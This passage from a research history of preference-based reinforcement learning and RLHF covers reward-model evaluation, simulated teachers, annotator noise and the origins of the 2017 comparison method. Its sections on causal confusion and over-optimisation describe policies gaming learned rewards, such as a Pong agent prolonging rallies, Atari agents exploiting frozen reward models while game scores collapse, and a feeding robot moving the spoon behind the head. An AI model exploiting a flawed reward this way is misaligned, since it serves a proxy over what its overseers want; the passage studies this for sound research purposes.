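EPIC, a distance measure that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, can also compare two neural-network rewards without training a policy. It compares their outputs rather than their parameters, because very different networks can compute the same reward. EPIC first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes differences with no effect on which policies are better. It then puts them on the same scale and measures how much they differ across a chosen set of situations. The result depends heavily on which situations are chosen. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, a reward trained on noisy answers was closer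 to the true reward than one trained on perfect answers when measured on the training situations (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the situations that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

Unlike the other tests, asking people whether they like the resulting behaviour requires neither a known reward nor the assumption that new situations resemble old ones. But the result depends on who judges and which pairs of behaviours they compare. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared robots trained with different reward models in 40 trials, without telling the judges which model had been used to train each robot. The judges were the researchers, who had also answered the comparisons used for training. They skipped pairs in which both robots failed equally, so the result shows which method was better but not how often either was good enough.

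### Why simulated teachers flatter a method

According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most existing work on preference-based reinforcement learning uses a scripted teacher, a program that calculates its answers from an engineered reward. Such a teacher can answer thousands of queries in moments, and the final policy can be scored exactly. It also makes the problem easier, because it often follows the same choice model that the learner assumes, can distinguish clips that look identical on a screen, and doesn't lose accuracy through boredom. Researchers also score the policy with the same reward that the teacher used, so the score covers everything that determines the teacher's preferences.

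Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect teachers. Each one departs from the ideal in a single way:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the standard choice model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Counts each time step 0.9 times as much as the next one |
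| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls clips equally good if their rewards are close |

For the myopic teacher, a moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts 35% as much as the last one. The benchmark covers two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Its main score is the true reward a policy earns divided by the true reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward.

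PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. A standard technique for handling wrong labels, which trains the model towards less extreme probabilities, didn't solve this problem. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the difference is trivial.

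These teachers are more realistic than an oracle, but they still don't resemble people very closely. The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the units of the reward. It chooses almost at random if clips typically differ by 0.1 points, and almost never errs if they differ by 10. Real people may also be short-sighted, careless and undecided all at once, but Lee and colleagues tested one weakness at a time. Every teacher's preferences in the benchmark are also still based on exactly what the score measures.

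In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on demonstrations and comparisons. Contractors' answers gave better results than simulated ones in only one of nine games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised the agent's death, which the game's score doesn't. Preferring that the agent stay alive isn't a mistake, but judging the agent by the game's score treats it as one.

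Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of a scripted teacher and found high rates of disagreement in every task. In a maze, for example, they considered which way a four-legged robot was heading, which the scripted teacher did not. When they trained a standard reward model on the human answers, the robot's average score across four mazes was 20, compared with 59 when it trained on the task's own reward. The robot averaged 49 with their alternative model, which lets the reward at each moment depend on what happened earlier in the clip and gives some moments more weight than others. On some easier tasks, the standard model did better with the scripted teacher than with people, so testing with only the scripted teacher would have understated its weakness.

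Simulated results are usually too optimistic, but not always. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of Kim and colleagues' reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm did much worse with a scripted teacher than with human answers. Simulated results therefore don't reliably predict how methods will rank when people answer the comparisons.

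### How often people disagree and contradict themselves

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. This is close to the 2017 method's allowance for random answers, which would make about 5% of answers wrong. Even a low error rate can matter. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that followed the standard choice model got fewer than 3% of answers wrong. Adding more comparisons from this teacher appeared to make the policy worse, although the proportion of errors stayed about the same.

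Two passengers can disagree without either being mistaken, because they may want different things. Some of the clearest measurements of this kind of disagreement come from language models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, and found that they disagreed on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one dataset. People have more to disagree about in text than in a two-second clip of a walking robot, so this figure shouldn't be applied directly to robots.

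Pooling answers from different people can still make a reward harder to learn in robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses only simulated answers in its main experiments, but it also has a separate test with crowdsourced answers. It suggests that the annotators in that test may have had several distinct sets of preferences, which a single reward has difficulty fitting.

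To separate mistakes from differences in taste, researchers can show the same person the same pair twice, preferably with the clips swapped. If the person errs with probability $e$ each time, independently, they will contradict themselves with probability

$$c = 2e(1-e).$$

An error rate of 5% to 10% would therefore produce contradictions in about 10% to 18% of repeated pairs. Robotics papers rarely report the contradiction rate, though it would be easy to estimate roughly for each person by repeating 20 of 150 queries. But repeating queries would miss consistent errors, such as those of the participant in Biyik and colleagues' driving study who mistook collisions for near misses.

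### Features the reward model cannot see

A reward model can't learn the value of something that is missing from its input. In a separate set of feeding experiments, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the reward model's input, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so only the reward model needed that information.

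This kind of failure is easier to detect than most because the EPIC distance from the true reward was large even on the training data, at 0.68 compared with 0.17 when the food was visible. Real people supply no true reward to measure against, but a designer can look for people whose answers the model predicts unusually badly. Katz and colleagues found that their learned driving feature generally helped such people most.

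Giving the reward model the raw information behind a missing feature may not be enough. In the itch-scratching task, the model received the current and previous points of contact and the force, which were sufficient to work out whether the robot had scratched properly. It still failed to learn this, even with more comparisons, a larger network or perfect answers. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single feature that directly indicated a successful scratch. Hand-written features therefore remain useful even when a neural network could in principle compute them.

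### When the reward latches on to the wrong thing

Giving the reward model more inputs creates the opposite risk, causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. In a related example from the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and agents learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

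In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front, so the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference in their positions looked almost the same in the data. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward. The learned reward gave speed a small bonus, and the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. As with the swerving car, a small error in the reward was multiplied by an extreme value.

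Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was relevant but the network used it wrongly. Larger networks didn't reliably help either. Imperfect answers made the problem worse in ways that test accuracy didn't reveal. When the teacher skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, the learned reward's test accuracy was at least as high as with an ideal teacher, but the resulting policy was far worse. Lee and colleagues had found skipping useful on the four-legged robot, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

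Asking people for reasons addresses causal confusion more directly. Hwang and colleagues also tested their method, ReCouPLe, on camera images, where it is especially easy for a reward model to rely on colour. After training on two tasks, a model without reasons judged only 17% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly in the picking task, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it was following the colour. With reasons, it got 71% right. After training on four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, the model got 53% right without reasons and 96% with them. Varied training data therefore removed part of the confusion even without reasons.

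Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. In the version without images, doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised the accuracy with reasons from 82% to 91%, while the models without reasons soon stopped improving. Replacing the single stated reason with 16 different phrasings didn't hurt. But in one of the four tasks, pulling the larger cube, the model without reasons did slightly better (91% against 86%). A program again supplied all the reasons.

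A designer can sometimes spot this kind of error by plotting the learned reward over a trajectory. Torne and colleagues did so for a robot setting a table. The rewards for separately named qualities rose around the moments when the robot placed each item. The reward learned from overall comparisons jumped near the end, when the robot had not just completed any part of the task. This was a single illustrative attempt, but such a plot can be made without knowing the true reward and takes little time to check.

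### When the policy exploits a reward that no longer changes

A reward can fit all the behaviour seen so far and still fail once the policy improves. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues sometimes learned to keep rallies going instead of scoring. This is probably because an untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so the reward model learns from its clips mainly that missing the ball is bad. Endless rallies would then earn a high predicted reward, with no later comparisons to correct it.

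Ibarz and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by freezing reward models from successful training runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In no game did these agents do significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed. In the original runs, new answers from a simulated teacher could correct each exploit as it appeared, but a frozen model kept any errors those answers had missed, and a new agent could exploit them.

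The remedy for a policy exploiting the learned reward is to keep collecting comparisons of its current behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When people kept supplying new comparisons, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but the score then recovered. This is good evidence for Atari games, where a short clip is often enough to show an exploit.

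Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward and policy further. Test error stayed very low, but the policy stayed poor. They describe this as a preliminary test, and they compared whole trajectories, which may make it harder to learn which part was bad. Still, fresh queries are not guaranteed to fix the learned reward. Designers who use them should check predictions separately on the newest comparisons, since an average over all the data can hide errors about the current policy's behavior.

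### Making the policy cautious

Another approach is to accept that the reward will be wrong in unfamiliar situations and discourage the policy from relying on it there. With an ensemble of reward models, a planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{cautious}} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

Suppose three models score a swerving overtake at 8, 2 and −1, and all score a steady one at 2. The swerving overtake has the higher mean, 3, but its standard deviation is about 3.7. With $\lambda = 1$, its cautious reward is about −0.7 and the steady overtake's is 2, so the car chooses the steady one. The penalty does not correct errors that all three models share, such as a wrong rule learned from spoons that always approached from the front.

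Kaufmann and colleagues list ensembles and limits on the policy among the remedies for over-optimising a reward. Tien and colleagues tested one such limit. They trained a network to distinguish situations in the comparison data from those the policy visited, and penalised the policy for situations that looked unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the results got worse. That network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward's. The experiment is a reason to be wary of correcting one frozen model with another, though a penalty that kept learning might do better.

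### What a study with 10 to 30 people can establish

Many of the user studies in robotics and driving have between 10 and 30 participants. That is enough to show that untrained people can use a method, and to detect a large difference between two methods. Suppose each of 15 people chooses between two robots. At least 12 must choose the same robot for the result to be significant by the usual statistical standard. If 70% of all people prefer the new robot, a study of 15 people will get a significant result only about 30% of the time, and a study of 30 people about 59% of the time. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

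Asking each person more questions tells researchers more about that person but not about everyone else. Ten students who each answer a hundred questions are still only ten people, and they may be younger and more used to computers than the people who will ride in the car. Many of these studies have each participant try both methods, which makes better use of a small group because each person's habits affect both results.

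Small studies are good at finding problems but poor at ruling them out. One participant who prefers a collision to leaving the road is enough to show that a method has to handle such answers. But if none of 30 participants objects to the way a car drives, up to about 10% of the population could still object, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rare dangers require far larger samples. A tester needs about 3,000 drives without a crash to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one drive in a thousand ends in one.

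## What the 2017 deep learning paper took from earlier work

If the work on robots and cars influenced RLHF, it most likely did so through Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which later authors often cite as the origin of the method. That paper has a lot in common with older ones. The team may have learned the shared parts from those papers, or may have reached them independently while working on the same problem.

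### Telling influence from parallel invention

The best evidence of influence is researchers saying what they used, since people have little reason to credit others for ideas they came up with alone. But a related-work section shows what a team knew when it finished the paper, which may be more than it knew when it designed the method. Missing credit is weaker evidence that there was no influence, because authors forget things, run out of space or pick up an idea in conversation.

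A shared component is good evidence of borrowing only if it is unusual, and the logistic choice formula is common. A match in cutting trajectories into clips of a few seconds is stronger evidence, because researchers could easily have chosen otherwise. But looking for matches will miss borrowed ideas that changed between the earlier work and the 2017 paper.

Publication dates can rule out influence but can't establish it, and ruling it out takes care because researchers give talks and circulate drafts months before a paper appears. A shared adviser, employer or workshop shows only that an idea could have passed between two people. Influence doesn't require such a connection, since researchers often learn from papers by people they have never met.

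### The debts that the team acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as *APRIL* (2012) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014), both by Akrour and colleagues. The 2017 algorithm loops through the same steps, but each round uses many pairs of clips instead of one new performance.

Christiano and colleagues also listed what they had changed. In their June 2017 preprint, they described the French researchers' tasks as simple enough for a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-coded features, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous tasks, while their own robots had dozens. The remark about features is a little unfair to *APRIL*, because Akrour and colleagues had the robot derive its features from its own sensor and motor readings, without any knowledge of the task. In the December conference version, Christiano and colleagues dropped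 the remark and said only that their tasks and behaviours were much more complex.

The expert in *APRIL* ranked whole trajectories, whereas the contractors in 2017 compared clips. According to the 2017 preprint, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as *APRIL* in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. This is only a rough estimate, because the expert in *APRIL* was a program.

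Wilson and colleagues had already proposed short clips in 2012, as an improvement on the French team's first method, which needed performances long enough to show how often the policy visited each kind of state. Christiano and colleagues say that their way of collecting judgments "closely follows" Wilson's 2012 paper. This is the clearest case of the 2017 paper taking something from earlier work, because the team acknowledged it, the dates fit, and the component is distinctive.

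Christiano and colleagues dropped Wilson and colleagues' requirement that both clips start from the same state. Meeting that requirement takes a simulator that can jump to any state and a supply of sensible states to start from. For a robot with dozens of degrees of freedom, a state picked at random is usually one the robot could never reach. Christiano and colleagues instead cut their clips from trajectories the policy had already produced.

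"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also correctly points out that Wilson and colleagues never tested their method on people. Other researchers had tested theirs, however. The French team had judged a real robot's performances themselves, and the 2017 preprint lists TAMER, COACH and a project on controlling a prosthesis as experiments with real human feedback. The number of answers and who gave them were new in 2017. The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm and had only a sentence or two describing each task. Akrour also singles out this large study with non-experts in his 2024 talk.

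The 2017 team credit Daniel and colleagues on how to choose queries, and call their own rule "similar". Both rules select queries about behaviour whose reward is uncertain. But Daniel and colleagues measured uncertainty with a Gaussian process, and their rules also favoured attempts that were likely to be good. The 2017 team trained several models and chose queries on which the models disagreed, which is closer to Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement. Wilson and colleagues had adapted that method from query by committee, a well-known way of choosing examples for a classifier, so the 2017 team could have learned the idea from many other sources in machine learning.

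In other respects the 2017 method resembles Daniel and colleagues' more than the credit suggests. In both, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gets its rewards from a separate reward model, queries are picked from stored trajectories, and querying continues as the policy improves. Daniel and colleagues could ask the expert only about attempts the robot had already made, because nobody knew which controls would produce a requested outcome. They also warned that a reward model trained only on the first policy's attempts would never be trained on good ones. Akrour lists picking from stored trajectories among the concessions that made deep networks possible, but Daniel and colleagues had already done this in 2014, without deep networks.

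Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of numerical ratings, which were Daniel and colleagues' main proposal, because they found that people gave comparisons much more consistently than scores. Daniel and colleagues had argued that ranking a new attempt against the previous best gives only one bit of information, whereas psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about something that varies in a single respect.

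"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" put less effort into choosing each question than earlier work had, and the costs given in the preprint suggest why. Training an agent on one Atari game took about a day and cost around $25 in computing. Answering 5,000 questions took a person about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. When answers cost about as much as computing, reducing the number of answers needed is no longer the main concern, at least where any contractor's answer will do.

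### What Christiano and Leike had written before

The earlier work credited in the paper doesn't establish where the team first got the idea of learning from comparisons, because Christiano had been writing about human feedback before he joined OpenAI. Christiano (2016) describes *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculation about how to design safe and efficient AI systems. Arbital has copies of the posts.

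In Arbital's copy of *Reward engineering*, Christiano makes a "simple proposal" for cases where human feedback is too expensive to ask for often. He suggests training a learner to predict human judgments and using its predictions instead. This is the idea of a reward model, and the 2017 paper opens with the same argument from cost. In Arbital's copy of *Efficient feedback*, he notes that different algorithms end up in different situations and so need different training data. The same problem arises when a policy changes during training.

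Arbital's copy of *Optimizing with comparisons* comes closest to the 2017 paper's method. Christiano thinks rating a machine's action on a scale would be hard, because the right number depends on what the machine is capable of and what else it could have done. Comparing two actions seems much easier to him. He suggests learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and using the predictor to train a system to produce good outputs. He calls this the most important application of comparisons and expects it to work much better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

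The post also proposes a way to handle circular preferences, which the 2017 method left out. Suppose a passenger prefers overtake $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$. No reward function fits all three answers, because $A$ would need a higher reward than itself. Christiano proposes treating such preferences as a game in which two players each pick an option, and the player whose option the person prefers wins a point. Here, the best strategy is to pick each overtake a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the preferences do come from a reward function, the game leads to the option with the highest reward. The 2017 reward model gives every clip a single number, so it can only treat circular preferences as mistakes.

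Christiano's index to the blog lists the post, and the index on another site was last edited on 2 February 2016. So the post probably predates the paper by more than a year, though somebody could have added it to the list later. The post doesn't mention the work on preference-based reinforcement learning. The only paper it names is a 2004 study by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning from demonstrations.

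Christiano may have known the French work already, since an informal blog post needn't cite everything its writer has read. But he argues from what rating would feel like and from game theory, and he didn't need robotics research for either. It is plausible that he came up with the central idea himself, and that the team then found the older methods and used them to work out details such as the clips. If so, the team wrote "the same basic approach" to acknowledge that Akrour and colleagues had the idea first, not because it had started from their papers.

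Leike's earlier work is more theoretical. In June 2016 he gave a talk on how agents should act in unknown environments, and said that practical algorithms were not its focus. Later that year he wrote a workshop paper with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about learners that incur a penalty for observing a reward. Judging by its title, that paper was not about comparisons. The 2017 paper cites it together with *APRIL* on how best to choose queries.

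### The origin of each component

The table sets the main parts of the 2017 method against their nearest predecessors.

| Component | Nearest earlier version | Credit given in 2017 | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice model | The logistic formula of the 1950s | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard | Statistics and psychology |
| Comparison of clips | Wilson and colleagues, with a shared starting state | Wilson and colleagues | Preference-based reinforcement learning |
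| Learning loop | Akrour and colleagues; Daniel and colleagues, with ratings | Akrour and colleagues | Preference-based reinforcement learning, Christiano's own ideas, or both |
| Query selection | Daniel and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues | Daniel and colleagues | Preference-based reinforcement learning and general machine learning |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | The creators of A2C and TRPO | Deep reinforcement learning |

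The source of the choice model is the easiest to identify. The 2017 team cites the statisticians and psychologists directly, and its formula differs from those of two earlier groups. Wilson and colleagues assumed that normally distributed noise disturbs the expert's judgment, and Akrour and colleagues assumed in 2014 that people never err once the difference in reward passes a certain size. In the preprint, the 2017 team also compares the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

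The 2017 paper's reinforcement learning algorithms didn't come from the work on preferences. Akrour and colleagues searched directly for policies with a high estimated score, and Wilson and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. But robotics still played some part, since Abbeel, who helped create TRPO, one of those algorithms, had earlier taught model helicopters to do aerobatics from demonstrations. Whether an idea came from robotics therefore depends on whether "robotics" means all robot learning or only the work on comparisons.

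The work on comparisons also borrowed from fields outside robotics. Akrour and colleagues took the selection rule in *APRIL* from research on recommender systems, and drew on a program that helps people choose how a computer should render an image. Christiano and colleagues cite the same rendering researchers, along with projects in which people's preferences guided the evolution of pictures and Super Mario characters. Their list of ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings includes one on controlling a dialogue system and one on language games, so this literature covered language before anyone applied the 2017 method to it.

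### The driving paper of July 2017

Sadigh and colleagues presented their driving paper at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after the deep learning preprint appeared. Conferences choose papers well in advance, so both teams had almost certainly developed their methods before either paper was public. Either team could have influenced the other only through a draft, a talk or a conversation.

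The deep learning preprint cites nothing by Sadigh, which is unsurprising given the timing. The conference version came out five months after the driving paper, but its related-work section doesn't mention that paper either. The team had revised the section since the preprint, so they could have added a reference if they had known of the paper and thought it relevant. Sadigh and colleagues say in their abstract that they build on label ranking, a branch of machine learning for predicting how to order a set of options.

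The two methods share little beyond what both teams could have found in older work. Both collect comparisons and fit a reward to them, but the deep learning paper has no equivalent of the driving paper's synthesised queries, volume removal or bound on the number of questions.

The two papers do have a link through Anca Dragan. She co-wrote the driving paper, and had also written a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and Abbeel. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, which the robot doesn't know at first. In a paragraph that appears in the preprint but not the conference version, Christiano and colleagues say their method could be seen as a special case of this game, in which the person's only possible move is to state a preference. The team clearly knew some of Dragan's work,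 but the paper they cited provides a general framework, not a way to learn from comparisons.

Christiano and Sadigh also both finished doctorates at Berkeley in 2017. Filan (2021), introducing Christiano on a podcast, gives that year for his doctorate in learning theory, and Bergal (2019) places him in Berkeley's theory group. Sadigh's *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences* dates her doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences to 2017. Her advisers, Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, co-wrote the driving paper, but neither appears in the deep learning paper's author list, references or acknowledgements. Two doctoral students at a large university can easily work on similar problems without ever discussing them.

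In the acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts. Both had co-written a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores, one of the ten that the team list as earlier work on human ratings and rankings. The deep learning paper therefore had at least two early readers from that research area, which makes its thorough crediting of earlier work less surprising.

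Researchers from several of these groups also spoke at the same event in Berkeley in spring 2016. It was hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which both worked on the risks of advanced AI. The programme in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016) lists Alan Fern, a co-author of the 2012 paper on clips, on 27 May, Christiano on 2 June, Hadfield-Menell on 8 June and Leike on 9 June. Christiano's talk was called "Training an aligned RL agent".

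There is little evidence that ideas about comparisons spread through this program. Fern spoke about recognising and explaining uncertainty, not about preferences. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that more than 50 people attended over the 22 days, with about 15 present on an average day, so two speakers a week apart may never have met. None of the driving paper's four authors was a scheduled speaker. The deep learning team did not cite or acknowledge the driving work, and the two 2017 papers have no author in common, so they are best explained as parallel work that drew on some of the same older ideas.

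### Whether robotics was separate from AI safety

The early robotics groups wanted to make robots easier to program. In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, a talk on the French team's work, Sebag (2013) began with swarm robots and Symbrion, a project that ran from 2008 to 2013, and described the aim as training a robot with limited resources. On a poster the following year, Akrour and colleagues presented their method as the next stage in programming. Programmers wrote specifications in the 1970s and supplied examples in the 1990s, they said, and now an expert would only have to judge what the computer proposed.

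Christiano and colleagues had a different motive, which was AI safety. They connect the difficulty of writing rewards to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cite Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, which announced free software based on the method, says the method was developed as a step towards safe AI.

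The technical problem was still much the same. Daniel and colleagues complained in 2014 that even experts write reward functions that make robots do things nobody wanted. They treated this as a practical obstacle to teaching a robot to grasp, while the safety researchers expected it to become more dangerous as machines became more capable. Sadigh's dissertation is also about safety, but in the sense used by engineers of cars and medical robots, who want proof that a system will stay within its limits.

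At Berkeley the two fields already overlapped before 2017. Dragan was publishing on how a car can learn from comparisons and, with Russell, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which deals with how a machine should act when it is unsure what people want. Russell argued at the MIRI colloquium that the whole field of AI should reorient itself towards provably beneficial systems.

The evidence from funding is also mixed. In their 2024 paper on batches of queries, Bıyık and colleagues thank military funders, the US National Science Foundation and the carmaker Ford, all ordinary sponsors of research on robots and cars. But in their 2019 paper on information gain, they thank the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. That grant came too late to have influenced the 2017 papers, but the institute had already supported the blog where Christiano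 proposed learning from comparisons.

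## What language-model training kept, dropped and developed on its own

Four papers, the first three from OpenAI and the last from Anthropic, took the 2017 method from simulated robots and Atari games to chatbots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows many kinds of written instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained a chat assistant.

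### Whom the four papers credit

The four papers certainly descend from the 2017 paper, because each has at least two of its six authors. Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers and led the team behind the second. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the first OpenAI paper and later the Anthropic one.

The language-model papers credit different earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to pick the best of several outputs. They mention a long history of learning rewards from people, but cite nothing by Akrour, Wilson, Daniel or Sadigh. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to "learning to rank", the methods that search engines use to order results, and call the work on simulated robots and games "a related line of research". That description is odd from a team led by Christiano, but fair for the reward model alone, since fitting scores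 to pairs was routine in search. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was first developed for "simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. Bai and colleagues take their training procedure from Stiennon's team.

Published histories of RLHF start at different points. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues look for who first used the method, and they begin with the preference-based methods of 2011. The OpenAI teams mostly name the work they built on, so Ouyang's team begins in 2017 and Stiennon's team refers readers to work in information retrieval.

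Robotics does appear twice in the 2020 paper. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 robotics study in which a learned reward also became misleading when a policy optimised it too hard. They also cite a 2020 paper by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, which puts many kinds of human feedback into one mathematical framework. Dragan had co-written the 2017 driving paper. But Stiennon and colleagues list her later paper among ideas to explore in future, so the citation is evidence that they knew of this work, not that they used it.

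### How the teams chose what to compare

| Paper | Shown at once | Source of the options | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4, pick the best | Starting model, or the model in training | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Several models, plus summaries written by people | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9, rank them | Mostly models trained on sample answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
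| Bai and colleagues | 2 | One model or two different ones | About 162,000 comparisons |

None of the four teams reports choosing pairs by how much the answer would teach the learner. Stiennon's team says it had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and did what seemed best at the time.

Ziegler and colleagues considered active selection. Their system for summaries collected answers while the model trained, which caused a lot of trouble because a bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless annotator, the reward model had already learned from some of that person's answers. They recommended gathering answers in batches instead, which they said would suit active learning because the human answers serve only to train the reward model. For methods, they pointed to general machine learning, not to the batch selection that Bıyık and Sadigh had published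 for driving the year before. Stiennon's team gathered answers in batches but did not use active selection.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected responses for quality because they wanted more comparisons between good responses, where their reward models were least reliable. At first, people compared responses from a model that had only learned to imitate a helpful assistant. In the next stage, the system usually generated 16 responses, scored them with an early reward model and showed people high-scoring ones. In the last stage, people compared responses from models that the team retrained about once a week.

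To test the approach, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, with the same settings. People clearly preferred the second. This is better evidence than most on the subject, because the amount of data can't explain the difference. It also agrees with Hu and colleagues' later finding, from simulated robots, that feedback helps most when it concerns what the policy does now. However, comparisons from later stages were harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices in 74% of new comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

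### Why a language model changes the economics of asking

When a passenger teaches a car, only that passenger can say what they want, so wasted questions try that person's patience. A company training a chatbot can hire more people to answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and the resulting model served all of OpenAI's customers, so the cost of each answer was spread over many users.

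This only works if the contractors' preferences carry over to other people. To test this, the team divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small difference suggests the annotators mostly had the same preferences. But they all worked for the same company under the same instructions, and the team says it aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

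A reward model for text starts as a copy of a language model that already represents grammar, topic and tone, so people's answers mainly have to show which of these they care about. Christiano and colleagues' network, by contrast, began with random parameters and had to learn from the answers what a good backflip looks like. In the story task, Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000. The pretrained network thus replaces the hand-written features used for the car.

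In Stiennon and colleagues' summary task, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Three annotators voting on a pair agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator, but the team still usually collected only one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence answers made the reward model worse. The team needed thousands of hours of annotators' time, and training the largest summariser with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

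Most of the work in answering each question is reading, because someone has to read the whole Reddit post before judging any summary of it. A third or fourth summary therefore adds little work. Ziegler's team gave this as its reason for showing four options, and Ouyang's team used as many as nine. In robotics, by contrast, a person has to watch every additional clip from start to finish.

Choosing questions one at a time is also awkward when annotators need a steady supply of work. Ziegler's system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting, so the reward model could not use the last answer to pick the next question.

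Still, the choice of pairs matters for text too. Stiennon's annotators agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, such as a machine's summary against a human one, but only about 65% of the time on two varied samples from the same trained model. The older ideas for choosing pairs can work here. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used a form of posterior sampling to choose pairs and a program to simulate the raters. Their learner needed far fewer comparisons than one that didn't take uncertainty into account. But a simulated rater, unlike a person, doesn't tire of close comparisons, which become more frequent as a model improves.

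### What happened to the choice model and the reward model

All four papers kept the standard choice model unchanged, with the reward model's score for a response, $r$, as the reward. Ziegler's team used Luce's version, which covers choices among several options. Bıyık and colleagues used it for robots in the same year, but both teams could have taken it directly from Luce.

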